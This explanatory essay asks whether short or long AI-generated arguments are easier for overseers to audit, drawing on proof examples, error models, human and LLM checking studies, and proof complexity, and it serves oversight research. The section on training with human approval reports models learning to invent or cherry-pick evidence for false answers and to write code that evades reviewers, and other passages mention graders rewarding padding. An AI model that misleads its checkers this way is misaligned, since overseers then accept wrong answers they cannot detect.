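# Are shorter AI-generated arguments easier or harder to audit?

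## What auditing an argument involves, and how arguments get shorter

An AI system that answers a hard question can attach an argument to its answer, such as a mathematical proof, a derivation, a program with comments, or a few paragraphs of reasoning. Someone then has to decide whether to accept the argument. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) that large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that write text, increasingly give people arguments they could not have produced themselves. The same claim can often be supported by either a short, clever argument or a long one that spells out every step and case. The short one may be easier to check because there is less text to search for errors, or harder because the reader has to take more on trust.

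### The vocabulary of auditing

The *overseer* is the person, weaker AI model or proof-checking program that must decide whether to accept the argument. An *audit* is the overseer's examination of the argument, and it succeeds when the overseer accepts a sound argument or rejects a flawed one. A *step* is one inference that the overseer must accept or reject as a unit. A *gap* is the reasoning that a reader has to supply to get from one written step to the next. Every argument has gaps. Most adults can fill the one in "n is even, so n² is even" within seconds, but the gap behind "it follows easily that" in a research paper can take a week to fill.

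A good auditing method needs both *completeness*, meaning that the overseer accepts correct arguments, and *soundness*, meaning that the overseer rejects incorrect ones, including those written to deceive. One without the other is of little use, because an overseer could achieve perfect completeness by accepting everything or perfect soundness by rejecting everything. Both terms come from the theory of interactive proofs, which studies how a weak checker can question a powerful, untrusted prover. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) use them to define checkability formally in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They acknowledge that neither people nor models will be perfectly complete or sound outside formal domains, so in practice they look for an overseer who recognises most correct solutions and rarely accepts wrong ones.

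*Legibility* is how well a given reader can judge an argument's correctness from its text. The text does not have to show how the AI system arrived at its answer. The system may reach an answer by an opaque process and still write a derivation that the reader can check.

An audit costs the time to read the text plus the work of filling its gaps. If L is the number of lines, r the reading time per line, and g₁ to gₖ the work that each gap demands, then

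cost = rL + (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ).

Length appears directly only in the reading term. Cutting the text from L lines to L′ makes the audit faster only if the reading time saved, r(L − L′), exceeds the time needed to fill any gaps the cut creates. The size of those gaps depends on the reader.

Readers also make mistakes when they check an argument. Zhang and colleagues model the overseer as a person with limited effort, attention and expertise, who may get even a well-chosen check wrong. Each additional check then makes a false claim less likely to get through, but it also adds a chance of wrongly rejecting a true one. In their protocol, the overseer starts with a high-level version of the argument and asks the AI system for details wherever a premise or an inference looks doubtful, so the argument's length is not fixed in advance.

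### A chessboard and 31 dominoes

Removing two diagonally opposite corners from an 8×8 chessboard leaves 62 squares. Thirty-one dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, cannot cover them exactly, and proofs of this differ enormously in length.

The plodding proof is an exhaustive search that goes through the squares in reading order and always covers the first open one. The squares above it and to its left are already full or missing, so its domino can only extend right or down. The search tries both. If neither neighbour is free, that branch fails and the search backs up to the last untried option. If every branch fails, no tiling exists. With at most two options for each of 31 dominoes, the 8×8 board allows up to 2³¹ branches, about two billion, but the true number is smaller because edges and earlier dominoes often rule out one of the options.

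A 4×4 board with the same two corners missing is small enough to show whole. There are six ways to fill its top two rows:

| Columns where a domino hangs from row 1 into row 2 | Columns where a domino hangs from row 2 into row 3 | Columns still open in row 3 | Dead ends that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4 | 2 | 1 |
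| 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |

All thirteen branches reach a dead end, most of them at the square directly above the missing lower corner. To audit the full search, a reader must check that every placement is legal and that every dead end really is one, which takes only a glance at the board in each case. The reader must also check that the search left out no option. This is the greater risk, because every line of a search that omits a branch can still be correct. Even after a full audit, the result covers only the 4×4 board.

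The colouring argument is much shorter. If the squares are coloured alternately black and white, each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes cover 31 black and 31 white squares. But opposite corners share a colour, and removing them leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other, so no tiling exists.

To check this version, the reader can number the rows and columns from 1 to 8 and colour each square according to whether its row number plus its column number is even or odd. Moving to an adjacent square changes that sum by one, so a domino covers one square of each colour. The missing corners have sums of 2 and 16, both even, so they share a colour. Each row of the full board has four squares of each colour, so the full board has 32 of each. These checks take a minute or two, and the same reasoning works for every square board with an even side.

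McCarthy (1999), in *Creative Solutions to Problems*, compresses the idea further, into a single sentence: "A domino covers two squares of opposite color." McCarthy writes that this will be enough for some people, while others may need a second sentence saying that the two removed squares have the same colour. The second sentence matters to an auditor because the first is also true of boards that can be tiled. Suppose an AI system used the one-sentence argument to claim that the board can't be tiled after two corners on the *same* side, say the top two, are removed. The claim is false, since three dominoes fill the six squares left in the top row and four fill each of the other seven rows. The omitted sentence is true of the original board but false of this one, so a reader who doesn't check the colours of the corners will accept both arguments.

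The colouring argument may be the harder one for a program to check. McCarthy (1964), in *A Tough nut for Proof Procedures*, posed the puzzle as a challenge to automated provers because the problem is easy to express in first-order predicate calculus, a standard formal language of logic, but the usual parity-and-counting proof is not. Programs later solved it by brute-force reasoning over 256 true-or-false variables, one for each square and direction. One took 5.3 seconds on a 1990s desktop processor.

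Getting a machine to accept the colouring argument itself took more effort. Paulson (1996), in *A Simple Formalization and Proof for the Mutilated Chess Board*, formalized it in Isabelle, a proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs and helps people write them). The work took just under 24 working hours and produced 17 theorems in a little over 200 lines. Proving that a domino consists of one even square and one odd square took a couple of those hours.

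Paulson remarks that anybody can grasp the argument instantly, and the 200 lines give some idea of how much a human reader fills in without noticing. One easily missed gap is that removing two even squares leaves fewer even squares than odd ones only because the board is finite. With infinitely many squares, the counting would prove nothing, since there are as many even integers as integers.

### Five ways to shorten an argument

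People use "shorter" for several operations that have quite different effects on the reader.

The mildest way to shorten an argument is to remove repetition. Three of the six rows in the table above leave the same squares open, and each leads to the same three dead ends. Proving once that this position is hopeless, and referring back to that proof twice, reduces the thirteen dead ends to seven. The reader has six fewer dead ends to check, but has the small added task of confirming that the proof applies at each reference.

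*Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) shortens the proofs that SAT solvers write by letting a proof establish a lemma, an intermediate result, once and then apply it many times. A SAT solver is a program that decides whether a set of true-or-false constraints can all hold together, and its proof is a long list of clauses, statements of the form "this or that or that". For a mutilated board of 1000×1000 squares, a proof that applied lemmas to many parts of the board was over nine times smaller than the flat version. Flat proofs reach a million clauses at boards of side 140, and the most compact proofs only at side 384. The gain in checking was smaller. The checking tools could handle flat proofs up to side 320 and compact ones up to side 420, beyond which running times passed 30,000 seconds. The compact proofs therefore seem to have been slower to check per clause.

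Skipping steps also shortens the text, but the reader has to do the skipped reasoning. McCarthy discusses another proof for the chessboard, due to Shmuel Winograd of IBM. An odd number of dominoes must project from each row into the next, so the seven boundaries between rows give an odd number of vertical dominoes. The same reasoning gives an odd number of horizontal ones. The total must therefore be even, but covering the board takes 31 dominoes. McCarthy shortens this proof to a brief hint that an odd number of dominoes project from the top row to the second, and leaves the reader to continue from there. McCarthy admits that presumably not everyone could do so, because counting the vertical dominoes produces no contradiction until one thinks of counting the horizontal ones as well. An overseer who cannot complete the proof has no way to tell whether the hint is a good one.

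A new definition or lemma can shorten an argument without leaving such a hole. For example, the puzzle can be stated without colour, but once a proof defines colour in one line, every later line can use it. The reader must then learn the concept and check that the definition matches its name. New definitions can also shorten solver proofs. Bryant and colleagues report that a standard solver, with no built-in way to count, produced a proof of over 65 million clauses for a 20×20 board. With extra variables that keep a running count modulo 3, a proof stays under a million clauses until the board reaches 140×140.

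A well-chosen definition can also shorten a proof. Paulson defines tilings by how to build them, starting with the empty set and adding dominoes that don't overlap any already placed. An earlier machine-checked proof with clumsier definitions took more than 500 lines, compared with Paulson's 200. By character count, which Paulson considers more accurate, it was 1.8 times as long. But the shortest definition isn't always the best. Two squares are adjacent if they share a row and their columns differ by one, or share a column and their rows differ by one. McCarthy notes that this can be shortened to say that the row and column differences add up to one, but warns that this "slightly tricky" abbreviation might make the proof more difficult for a computer program.

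An argument can also get shorter because each line does more. One stronger rule in solver proofs allows new variables, which are needed for counting. A program checks an ordinary line by assuming that the new clause is false and following the immediate consequences to a contradiction. To check a line under the stronger rule, it may have to examine every existing clause that contains the opposite of one chosen term. Automated tactics, which are commands that leave a proof assistant to find the steps, let a single line do even more. Paulson uses four commands to prove that two non-overlapping tilings combine into a tiling, and one command hands the main case to an automatic search. Isabelle repeats that search whenever it runs the script, so its check omits no steps, and the whole development takes 21 seconds. But a person reading the script sees only a tactic's name in place of the reasoning,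 and must either reconstruct the reasoning or trust the machine.

Replacing many cases with one idea changes the reader's work the most. The colouring argument replaces a huge number of trivial checks with a handful that need some understanding, and the conclusion depends on every one of them. Marvin Minsky of MIT proposed an intermediate proof, which starts next to a missing corner and works out, diagonal by diagonal, how many dominoes must project into the next diagonal. Dominoes from each side cover only three of the eight squares on the long middle diagonal, so two squares stay uncovered. The reader checks a few subtractions and needs no colours, but the numbers apply only to the 8×8 board. McCarthy reports that a one-sentence instruction was enough to convey this proof to "a sample of one veterinarian".

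### What pushes arguments to be short or long

Ease of auditing rarely determines the length of an AI system's output. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes computing time and money. Developers can train models to be brief with a length penalty, which lowers the reward for longer outputs. Human attention is also scarce, and Zhang and colleagues point out that checking a long proof in a single pass may exceed a reviewer's knowledge or available time. Kirchner and colleagues worry that a very capable but poorly aligned system might write efficient code that sacrifices legibility for conciseness or speed.

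Other pressures favour length. Models answer more accurately when they write out a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before the answer, so developers who want correct answers have a reason to accept long texts. Readers can also reward length for its own sake. Zhang and colleagues note that language models that grade other models' answers are prone to this. Training a model to score well with such a grader would encourage padding.

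Accurate solutions are not always legible. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get correct answers to grade-school math problems, people with limited time found its solutions hard to evaluate. Training the model to be checkable as well kept its solutions legible, but it then solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. This loss of accuracy is called the *legibility tax*.

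## How the number and size of steps affect what a checker catches

Spelling out an argument turns a few large steps into many small ones. Each small step is easier for the overseer to judge, but there are more of them, and any judgement can be wrong. Simple arithmetic shows when the extra steps are worth having.

### A model of step errors

Suppose an overseer judges an argument one step at a time and accepts it only if every step passes. Let d be the probability that the overseer rejects a flawed step, and f the probability of rejecting a good one. This illustrative model assumes that a flawed argument has exactly one flawed step and that the judgements are independent, so a mistake on one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake on the next.

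The overseer wrongly rejects a sound argument of n steps with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 0.02, that is 8% for 4 steps and 55% for 40. A flawed argument gets through only if the overseer misses the flaw and also finds no fault with the n − 1 good steps, so the probability of wrongly accepting it is

(1 − d)(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹.

Suppose a four-step argument has steps so large that the overseer's chance of spotting a flaw, d, is only 0.5, and that splitting the steps raises d to 0.9.

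| Steps | d | f | Sound arguments the overseer rejects | Flawed arguments the overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 8% | 47% |
| 12 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 22% | 8% |
| 40 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 55% | 5% |
| 40 | 0.9 | 0.002 | 8% | 9% |

Going from 4 steps to 40 at the same f cuts wrongful acceptances from 47% to 5%, but the overseer then rejects more than half of all sound arguments. Some of the improvement is accidental. An overseer with d = 0.9 misses one flaw in ten. False alarms about good steps then lead it to reject more than half of the arguments whose flaw it missed, which brings wrongful acceptances down to 5%. Those rejections are correct, but the overseer can't tell the writer what to fix.

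Whether this is a good trade depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If half of the incoming arguments are flawed, then 34% of the arguments that pass a four-step audit are flawed, compared with 9% for a forty-step audit. Someone approving changes to a power station's control software might accept many wrongly rejected arguments in exchange for the lower rate, but someone who needs a usable answer by the afternoon might not.

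We can compare the audits without deciding how serious each kind of error is by subtracting the probability of rejecting a sound argument from the probability of rejecting a flawed one. The difference is (d − f)(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹, which is 45 percentage points for 4 steps, 70 for 12 steps and 40 for 40 steps. Splitting an argument into more steps helps as long as it makes flaws much easier to see, but once d stops rising, further splitting only adds false alarms.

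That conclusion changes if small steps also produce fewer false alarms. A tenfold increase in the number of steps has to come with roughly a tenfold fall in the false alarm rate f to keep the overseer from rejecting more sound arguments, as in the last row of the table. For a proof-checking program both error rates are practically zero, so extra steps only add running time. A human overseer can lower f by rechecking every step that seemed wrong and rejecting it only if it still does. In practice a second look by the same person is hardly independent of the first, but if it were, f would drop from 0.02 to 0.0004, and the overseer would reject under 2% of sound forty-step arguments. The detection rate d would also drop, from 0.9 to 0.81, and 19% of flawed arguments would get through.

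### Sharing a fixed amount of time

So far the overseer has had as much time as each step needed. Suppose instead that the whole audit lasts B minutes, divided equally among n steps, and that each minute spent on a step removes a constant fraction of the remaining chance of missing a flaw. Then

1 − d = e^(−B/(nτ)),

where τ measures, in minutes, how hard a step is to judge. Halving the time replaces the chance of missing a flaw by its square root, which is always larger. If a 40-minute audit of 40 small steps gives d = 0.9, a 20-minute audit gives 0.68 and a 10-minute audit gives 0.44. The share of flawed arguments that get through rises from 5% to 14% and then to 26%. That is with f held at 0.02, although haste would probably raise it too.

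By the formula, cutting a step into ten pieces raises d under a fixed budget only if the overseer can judge each piece as reliably as the whole step in less than a tenth of the time. If each piece takes exactly a tenth of the time, d stays the same, but there are ten times as many chances of a false alarm. The example above assumes a much larger saving, with the overseer reaching d = 0.5 in 18 seconds on a small step and in ten minutes on a large one. Savings that large are possible when the overseer spent most of the ten minutes working out what the missing steps were, but unlikely when the writer has only split a paragraph into sentences.

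If each step takes 15 seconds to read, reading forty steps uses up a ten-minute audit before any checking begins. Kirchner and colleagues gave people 45 seconds to judge a maths solution, enough time to read three steps at that pace. Checkers also tire, as people reviewing large code changes do, so d falls for the steps they reach last.

Zhang and colleagues reach a similar condition without assuming independence. In their model, a person is more likely to carry out a check correctly with more effort and expertise, and less likely with a higher load, meaning how much the person must read and keep in mind. If total effort is fixed, splitting one check into several makes an error-free review more likely only if the loads of the pieces add up to less than the original load, by enough to make up for spreading the effort more thinly.

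One worked example is checking a matrix product, where the checker should accept a false claim at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time. Multiplying the matrices directly is an exact test, but under the example's assumptions a person does it correctly only 93.8% of the time, so the guaranteed limit on false acceptance is 6.2%, which is too high. Five rounds of Freivalds' check meet both targets, with guarantees of at most 3.3% false acceptance and at least 91.1% true acceptance. Each round multiplies both sides of the equation by a random vector and, if done correctly, exposes a wrong product at least half the time. This advantage depends on the assumed load of direct multiplication, which also meets both targets if that load is halved.

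Each round of Freivalds' check tests the entire product, so repeating it keeps lowering the chance of missing an error. In most written arguments, a flaw in one step shows up only when the overseer checks that step. Zhang and colleagues describe an organiser who checks a conference schedule for clashes by picking requirements at random from a complete list. With one clash among 100 requirements, each pick has a 1% chance of finding it. The organiser would need 299 picks to bring the risk of missing it below 5%, while going through the whole list would take only 100 checks.

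### One step per judge

Ought, a research organisation, tried this kind of audit on people in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) to test whether a group can judge an argument when each member sees only a fragment of it. For each of 51 film reviews by Roger Ebert, an expert read the whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The claim could be true or false, and the expert was at least 90% confident which it was. The expert then built a tree of subclaims supporting the claim, each backed by quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations intended to undermine each step.

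Each judge saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its supporting and opposing quotations, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true on that evidence. At least four people judged every step. Ought combined their estimates and applied a weakest-link rule, which rejected the whole claim if any step looked invalid. The step-error model uses the same acceptance rule. The analysis covers 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, each in three versions.

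| What the judges saw | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| The claim with quotations (one step) | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Subclaims, each with its own quotations (4.2 steps on average) | 0.91 | 0.42 |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted. The judges were guessing when they had no evidence. The perfect precision in the first row means little because the rule accepted only two claims.

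In the other two rows, smaller steps did better by only a couple of trees. The rule accepted ten true claims and one false one with subclaims, compared with nine true and two false with one step. Ought concluded that the results don't show a significant difference. The judges who decided whether subclaims supported a main claim also had more text, up to 600 characters instead of 400.

The figures are also favorable because Ought chose two settings after seeing the data: how pessimistically to combine the judges' estimates, and how high the combined estimate had to be for a step to pass. It chose them separately for each version to get the highest recall with precision above 80%. Other settings did much worse. When steps needed a median estimate above 75% to pass, the trees with subclaims had 60% precision and 25% recall.

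To examine the mistakes more closely, Ought used a more ordinary setting, in which the trees with subclaims produced 9 false acceptances and 12 false rejections. Fitting the step-error model to those counts gives a false-alarm rate, f, of about 15% and a d of about 39%. This estimate is crude, but it suggests that the 2% false-alarm rate used earlier is optimistic. At 15%, an overseer would accept only about one in five sound ten-step arguments. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees, not just by the judges, contributed substantially to 8 of the 12 false rejections, so some of the supposedly good steps were flawed.

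The nine false acceptances had two main causes. In eight, a step was too complex for the judges, and also in eight, the judges failed to notice that essential evidence was missing. Seven trees had both problems.

One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was actually excited about the spread of the film's artistic take on history. The claim's subclaims were that the reviewer emphasises the film's political statements, emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism, describes its politically charged reception and is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban. Together these seem to support the claim, but none of them connects the excitement to the politics. The second expert couldn't point this out because rebuttals had to be quotations, and there was no sentence to quote that would show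 the connection was missing.

Smaller steps might help with complexity, and Ought proposed larger trees for that reason. It is less clear that they help when evidence is missing. A judge can approve every sentence in an argument and still not notice that a necessary one is missing, as can happen with McCarthy's one-sentence domino argument when the removed corners have different colours. To catch the omission, the judge has to work out what the claim would need before reading what the writer supplied.

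Splitting can also remove the context that exposes a flaw. Another false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists, and the quotations supporting it called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The rest of the review makes clear that they are immature adults, one of them a college graduate. The expert couldn't fit these scattered hints into a 200-character rebuttal. d is close to zero for a judge who sees only the quotations, however carefully the judge reads.

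The false rejections suggest that longer arguments would help. In six of the twelve, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a review might spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word. A few short quotations can't convey that kind of evidence. Ought hoped that five-level trees would do better than two-level ones, but this experiment didn't go beyond two levels.

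### AI checkers and proof length

AI systems can check arguments far longer than Ebert trees. Arguments in formal logic are a convenient test because a program can establish which ones are sound. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) gave 24 language models proofs written in a very small formal language. In their first set, an ordinary line applies one basic rule of logic, so the proofs vary in the number of steps but the steps are roughly the same size. The models had to decide whether each proof was correct and, if it wasn't, identify the first error.

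The first set had 300 proofs, half of them flawed, with a median length of 29 lines. Overall accuracy ranged from 94% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 23% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Proof length affected accuracy much less than the choice of model did. The ten strongest models became slightly less accurate as proofs approached 50 lines, and the best stayed above 80% at every length. Accuracy fell more steeply for the 14 weaker models, but still modestly. In another set, with a median of about 72 steps and few proofs above 150, length again made little difference to the accuracy of the twelve strongest models.

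Results were very different for a set of 50 proofs between 720 and 987 lines long. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested only the four strongest models at the time, expecting the rest to do no better than guessing. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 65%, GPT-5.2 64%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 48% and GPT-5.4 44%. Asking only for a yes-or-no verdict raised the scores by just two to four points, so locating the errors was not the main difficulty. Since 41 of the 50 proofs were correct, a program that always answered "correct" would have scored 82% on those verdicts. Gemini scored 52%, so it must have rejected at least 15 correct proofs, even if it accepted all nine flawed ones.

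The step-error model may explain how a checker can work well on 30-line proofs but fail on 800-line ones. If a checker raises a false alarm on one good line in a thousand, it rejects 3% of sound 30-line proofs, which would be hard to notice in a test, but 57% of sound proofs with 839 lines, the average length in the long set. Nesting may also have contributed. The long proofs contained an average of 215 subproofs, each resting on its own temporary assumption, and a typical subproof sat inside several others. A checker has to keep track of which assumptions are in force at every line. Without long proofs that have no nesting for comparison, we can't tell how much of the drop in performance came from length and how much from nesting. All four models have since been superseded, and newer ones may handle both.

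Weak checkers often accept or reject most proofs regardless of their content. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300 short proofs, while Llama 3.1 405B accepted 84% of them. A strong model's high overall accuracy can hide a mediocre d, particularly when most of the test proofs are sound. On the medium-length set, where only 53 of 300 proofs were flawed, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 93% overall but 75% on the flawed proofs.

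Some evidence suggests that models judge steps well in isolation. Arkoudas and Batzoglou collected flawed proofs written by nine leading models, picked one bad step from each proof and asked the model that wrote it whether the step was valid. GPT-5.2, for instance, had concluded A15 from "A16 or A15". Every model recognised all of its sampled errors, between 58 and 161 per model, and supplied a counterexample for each. The average difficulty ratings were all below 2 on a scale from 1 (trivial) to 5 (very hard). The test contained no valid steps, so it doesn't measure how often the models would have rejected those. It also compares writing a step with checking it, whereas an auditor would want to compare checking a step in context with checking it alone.

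The models were inconsistent even as checkers. GPT-5 rejected one proof for skipping a double negation but accepted another that did the same. A second run might catch errors missed because of this inconsistency, but it would help little when the model makes the same mistake every time.

### Longer explanations and confidence

In the step-error model, d depends only on the overseer's ability and the size of the steps. Wording also affects d, and a writer with plenty of room can add wording that reassures the reader.

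Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length of explanations. They showed 179 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o to exam-style or trivia questions and asked them how likely each answer was to be correct. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it.

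People were more confident after short explanations than after none, and more confident still after long ones, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, the chance that a reader had rated the correct one higher was 54% for long explanations and 57% for the version without reasons. Pure guessing would give 50% on this measure, called the area under the curve. The statistical test gave moderate evidence that there was no real difference between the two.

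In the step-error model, the extra words lowered both f and d, because readers became more willing to accept everything, sound or not. The probabilities the models assigned internally to their own answers were more informative than the explanations, scoring 75% to 78% on the same measure. When Steyvers and colleagues selected explanations whose stated certainty matched those probabilities, readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the few words expressing doubt helped them more than another eighty words of reasons did.

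However, these readers had little chance to audit anything. Most lacked expertise in the subjects, and for the trivia questions they were instructed not to look up the answers. After seeing the model's answers to the exam-style questions, people chose the same answer 82% of the time, and when they overruled the model they were right less often than it was. The experiment is therefore good evidence about length as a cue for people who can't check the content, but much weaker evidence about a mathematician reading a proof, where an added line may make a gap visible.

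A longer error report can be a sign that the report is wrong. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that DeepSeek-V3's error reports averaged 281 characters when they were correct and 424 when the model had wrongly rejected a sound proof. Several other models showed the same pattern. Their mistaken reports tended to ramble, and some ended by concluding that the proof was sound.

### Training on human approval

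If people reward reassuring text, training a model on their approval could teach it to reassure. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually trains a second model to predict which outputs people will prefer and uses its predictions as the reward. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects human checking. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes per story question and ten per program. The programming judges were students who could write and run their own tests.

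Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed correctness. On story questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, that share rose by 18 points. The trained story model learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to build consistent arguments for false answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and avoided the common errors people look for.

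Later work has weakened the claim that ordinary training caused this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories off so early that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never saw the stories. Under those conditions, the model couldn't learn to be right, and the reward could favour only persuasive arguments. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with about 50% after training in the original setup.

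They did not repeat the human study, and nothing they found contradicts its result. People with a few minutes each accepted more wrong answers after a model had been optimised, intentionally or not, to sound right. It is still unclear how often a properly built training process produces such a model.

The programming half of the experiment limited programs to 384 tokens, and Chandna and colleagues suggest that this may have pushed the model to write denser code to avoid being cut off. If so, the limit caused some of the unreadability that Wen and colleagues attribute to human approval. Nobody has run an experiment to separate the two effects.

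### When an explanation helps people verify

Many experiments have compared people working with and without AI explanations, and the results conflict. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that this is because an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and an account of how the AI reasoned usually doesn't. They add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation looks like. If they are right, researchers need to ask what a reader could check an explanation against before asking whether it should be long or short.

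Fact-checking is a useful case because readers can be given something to check against. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si and colleagues (2023) had people judge claims with no help, with retrieved passages, with a language model's explanation, or with both. Another group of judgments used a contrastive explanation, which argues both for and against a claim. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, explanations made people more efficient but led them to accept answers that were convincingly wrong.

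People who had help were also overconfident when they were wrong, with average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Explanations, including contrastive ones, left people less confident than retrieved passages did, but they were less confident in their correct judgements as well as their wrong ones. Time spent and accuracy were almost unrelated across all conditions, with a correlation of 0.1. Among people who saw only an explanation, the correlation was −0.54, so those who took longer tended to do worse. That could mean that rereading a persuasive text is a poor use of time, or that people spend longer on hard claims.

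In the protocol that Zhang and colleagues propose, the overseer counts only completed checks as evidence for a claim, and each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim. The AI system's clarifications may guide what the overseer examines next, but they are not evidence themselves. A longer explanation therefore helps only through the checks it makes possible.

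## What proof complexity says about short and long proofs

People and AI models make mistakes when they audit. Proof complexity, the branch of theoretical computer science that studies how long proofs have to be, avoids this problem by using a simple program as the overseer, which checks each line against a fixed list of rules and never makes a mistake. A formal proof also has no gaps for the program to fill, so auditing it takes only as much work as reading it. In this setting, mathematicians can prove how much shorter a proof becomes when its writer may use a definition, a lemma or a stronger rule.

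### Proof systems and proof size

Most of proof complexity concerns tautologies, formulas such as "p or not p" that are true whatever the truth values of their variables. Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, studied how efficiently different sets of rules prove tautologies. They define a proof system as a function that takes a string, the proof, and returns the tautology it proves. A program must be able to compute the function in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the proof's length. The system is complete if every tautology has a proof, and sound if only tautologies do.

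A truth table counts as a proof in this sense. It covers every case, with one row for each combination of truth values, so a formula with 30 variables needs over a billion rows. Truth tables still qualify because the definition limits checking time only relative to the length of the proof and sets no limit on the length itself.

The *size* of a proof is the number of symbols in it, although many theorems are about the number of lines instead. Proof system A *simulates* proof system B if, for every proof in B, A has a proof of the same statement that is at most polynomially larger. A *p-simulates* B if a program can also translate B's proofs into A's in polynomial time.

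Pitassi and Santhanam, in *Effectively Polynomial Simulations*, state Cook and Reckhow's theorem that some proof system has polynomial-size proofs of all tautologies if and only if NP = coNP. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a program can check quickly, and coNP is the class whose "no" answers have them. Whether the two classes are equal is one of the main open questions in computer science, and most researchers expect them to differ. If they do, some tautologies will have only proofs that are vastly longer than the tautologies themselves, whatever proof system an overseer adopts.

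### Resolution as case analysis

Resolution proves a formula by showing that its negation is contradictory. The writer first expresses the negation as a list of clauses. The only rule is that "A or x" and "B or not x" together give "A or B". A proof ends when it reaches the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so can't be true.

A failed search turns directly into a resolution proof. Suppose a search tries x true and then x false, and both branches end by violating a clause. Resolving those two clauses on x gives a new clause that the assignment already violated before x was set. Repeating this from the dead ends back to the start produces the empty clause. A resolution proof can also use a clause any number of times, so it doesn't have to repeat identical parts of the search.

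The standard test is the pigeonhole principle, which is that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n. Let P(i, j) mean that pigeon i is in hole j. One clause for each pigeon requires it to be in at least one hole, and one clause for each hole and pair of pigeons forbids both from being in that hole. Three pigeons and two holes give nine clauses.

Ten resolution steps refute the clauses that place three pigeons in two holes with at most one pigeon per hole. If pigeon 1 is in hole 1, pigeons 2 and 3 must both be in hole 2, which is forbidden. Four steps use this reasoning to derive the clause "pigeon 1 is not in hole 1". Four more rule out hole 2 for pigeon 1, and the last two combine these results with the clause "pigeon 1 is in hole 1 or hole 2" to reach a contradiction.

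With n holes, a plain search has to try every way of placing the first n pigeons in separate holes, which is about 3.6 million ways for ten holes. Resolution can do better by ignoring which pigeon is in which hole. For each set of k holes, it derives a clause that rules out fitting the first k + 1 pigeons into that set. The proof then takes n(n + 3)2ⁿ⁻² steps, or 33,280 for ten holes, but its length still roughly doubles with each extra hole.

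Armin Haken proved in 1985 that some growth of this kind is unavoidable, because for large n every resolution proof of the principle has at least cⁿ clauses, where c is a constant greater than 1. The lecture notes by Nordström and de Rezende (2023), in *Computability and Complexity*, explain the result as resolution's inability to count. A person can finish the proof by seeing that eleven is more than ten, but a clause can only list alternatives, and expressing that at most ten of 110 statements are true takes an enormous number of clauses.

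### One definition that removes a pigeon

In 1976 Stephen Cook got around the problem with a rule for defining new variables in the proof. Resolution with this rule is called *extended resolution*.

Cook's idea is to send the last pigeon away, close the last hole, and give any pigeon who was in the last hole the place that the last pigeon has left. In the new arrangement, pigeon i is in hole j under this condition:

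Q(i, j) = P(i, j) or [P(i, n) and P(n + 1, j)].

The proof must show that the new arrangement obeys the same rules with n pigeons and n − 1 holes. Suppose two pigeons now share hole j. If neither moved, they shared it before. If only one moved there, the other was already sharing it with the last pigeon. If both moved, both had been in the last hole. The original clauses forbid all three cases. Seven resolution steps are enough for each combination of two pigeons and a hole, and 2n steps show that a given pigeon still has a hole. Repeating the procedure eventually leaves two pigeons and one hole.

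| Holes | Original clauses | Steps in the resolution proof above | Steps and definition clauses in Cook's proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 25 |
| 5 | 81 | 320 | 725 |
| 10 | 561 | 33,280 | 10,175 |
| 20 | 4,221 | about 121 million | 151,375 |
| 30 | 13,981 | about 266 billion | 747,100 |

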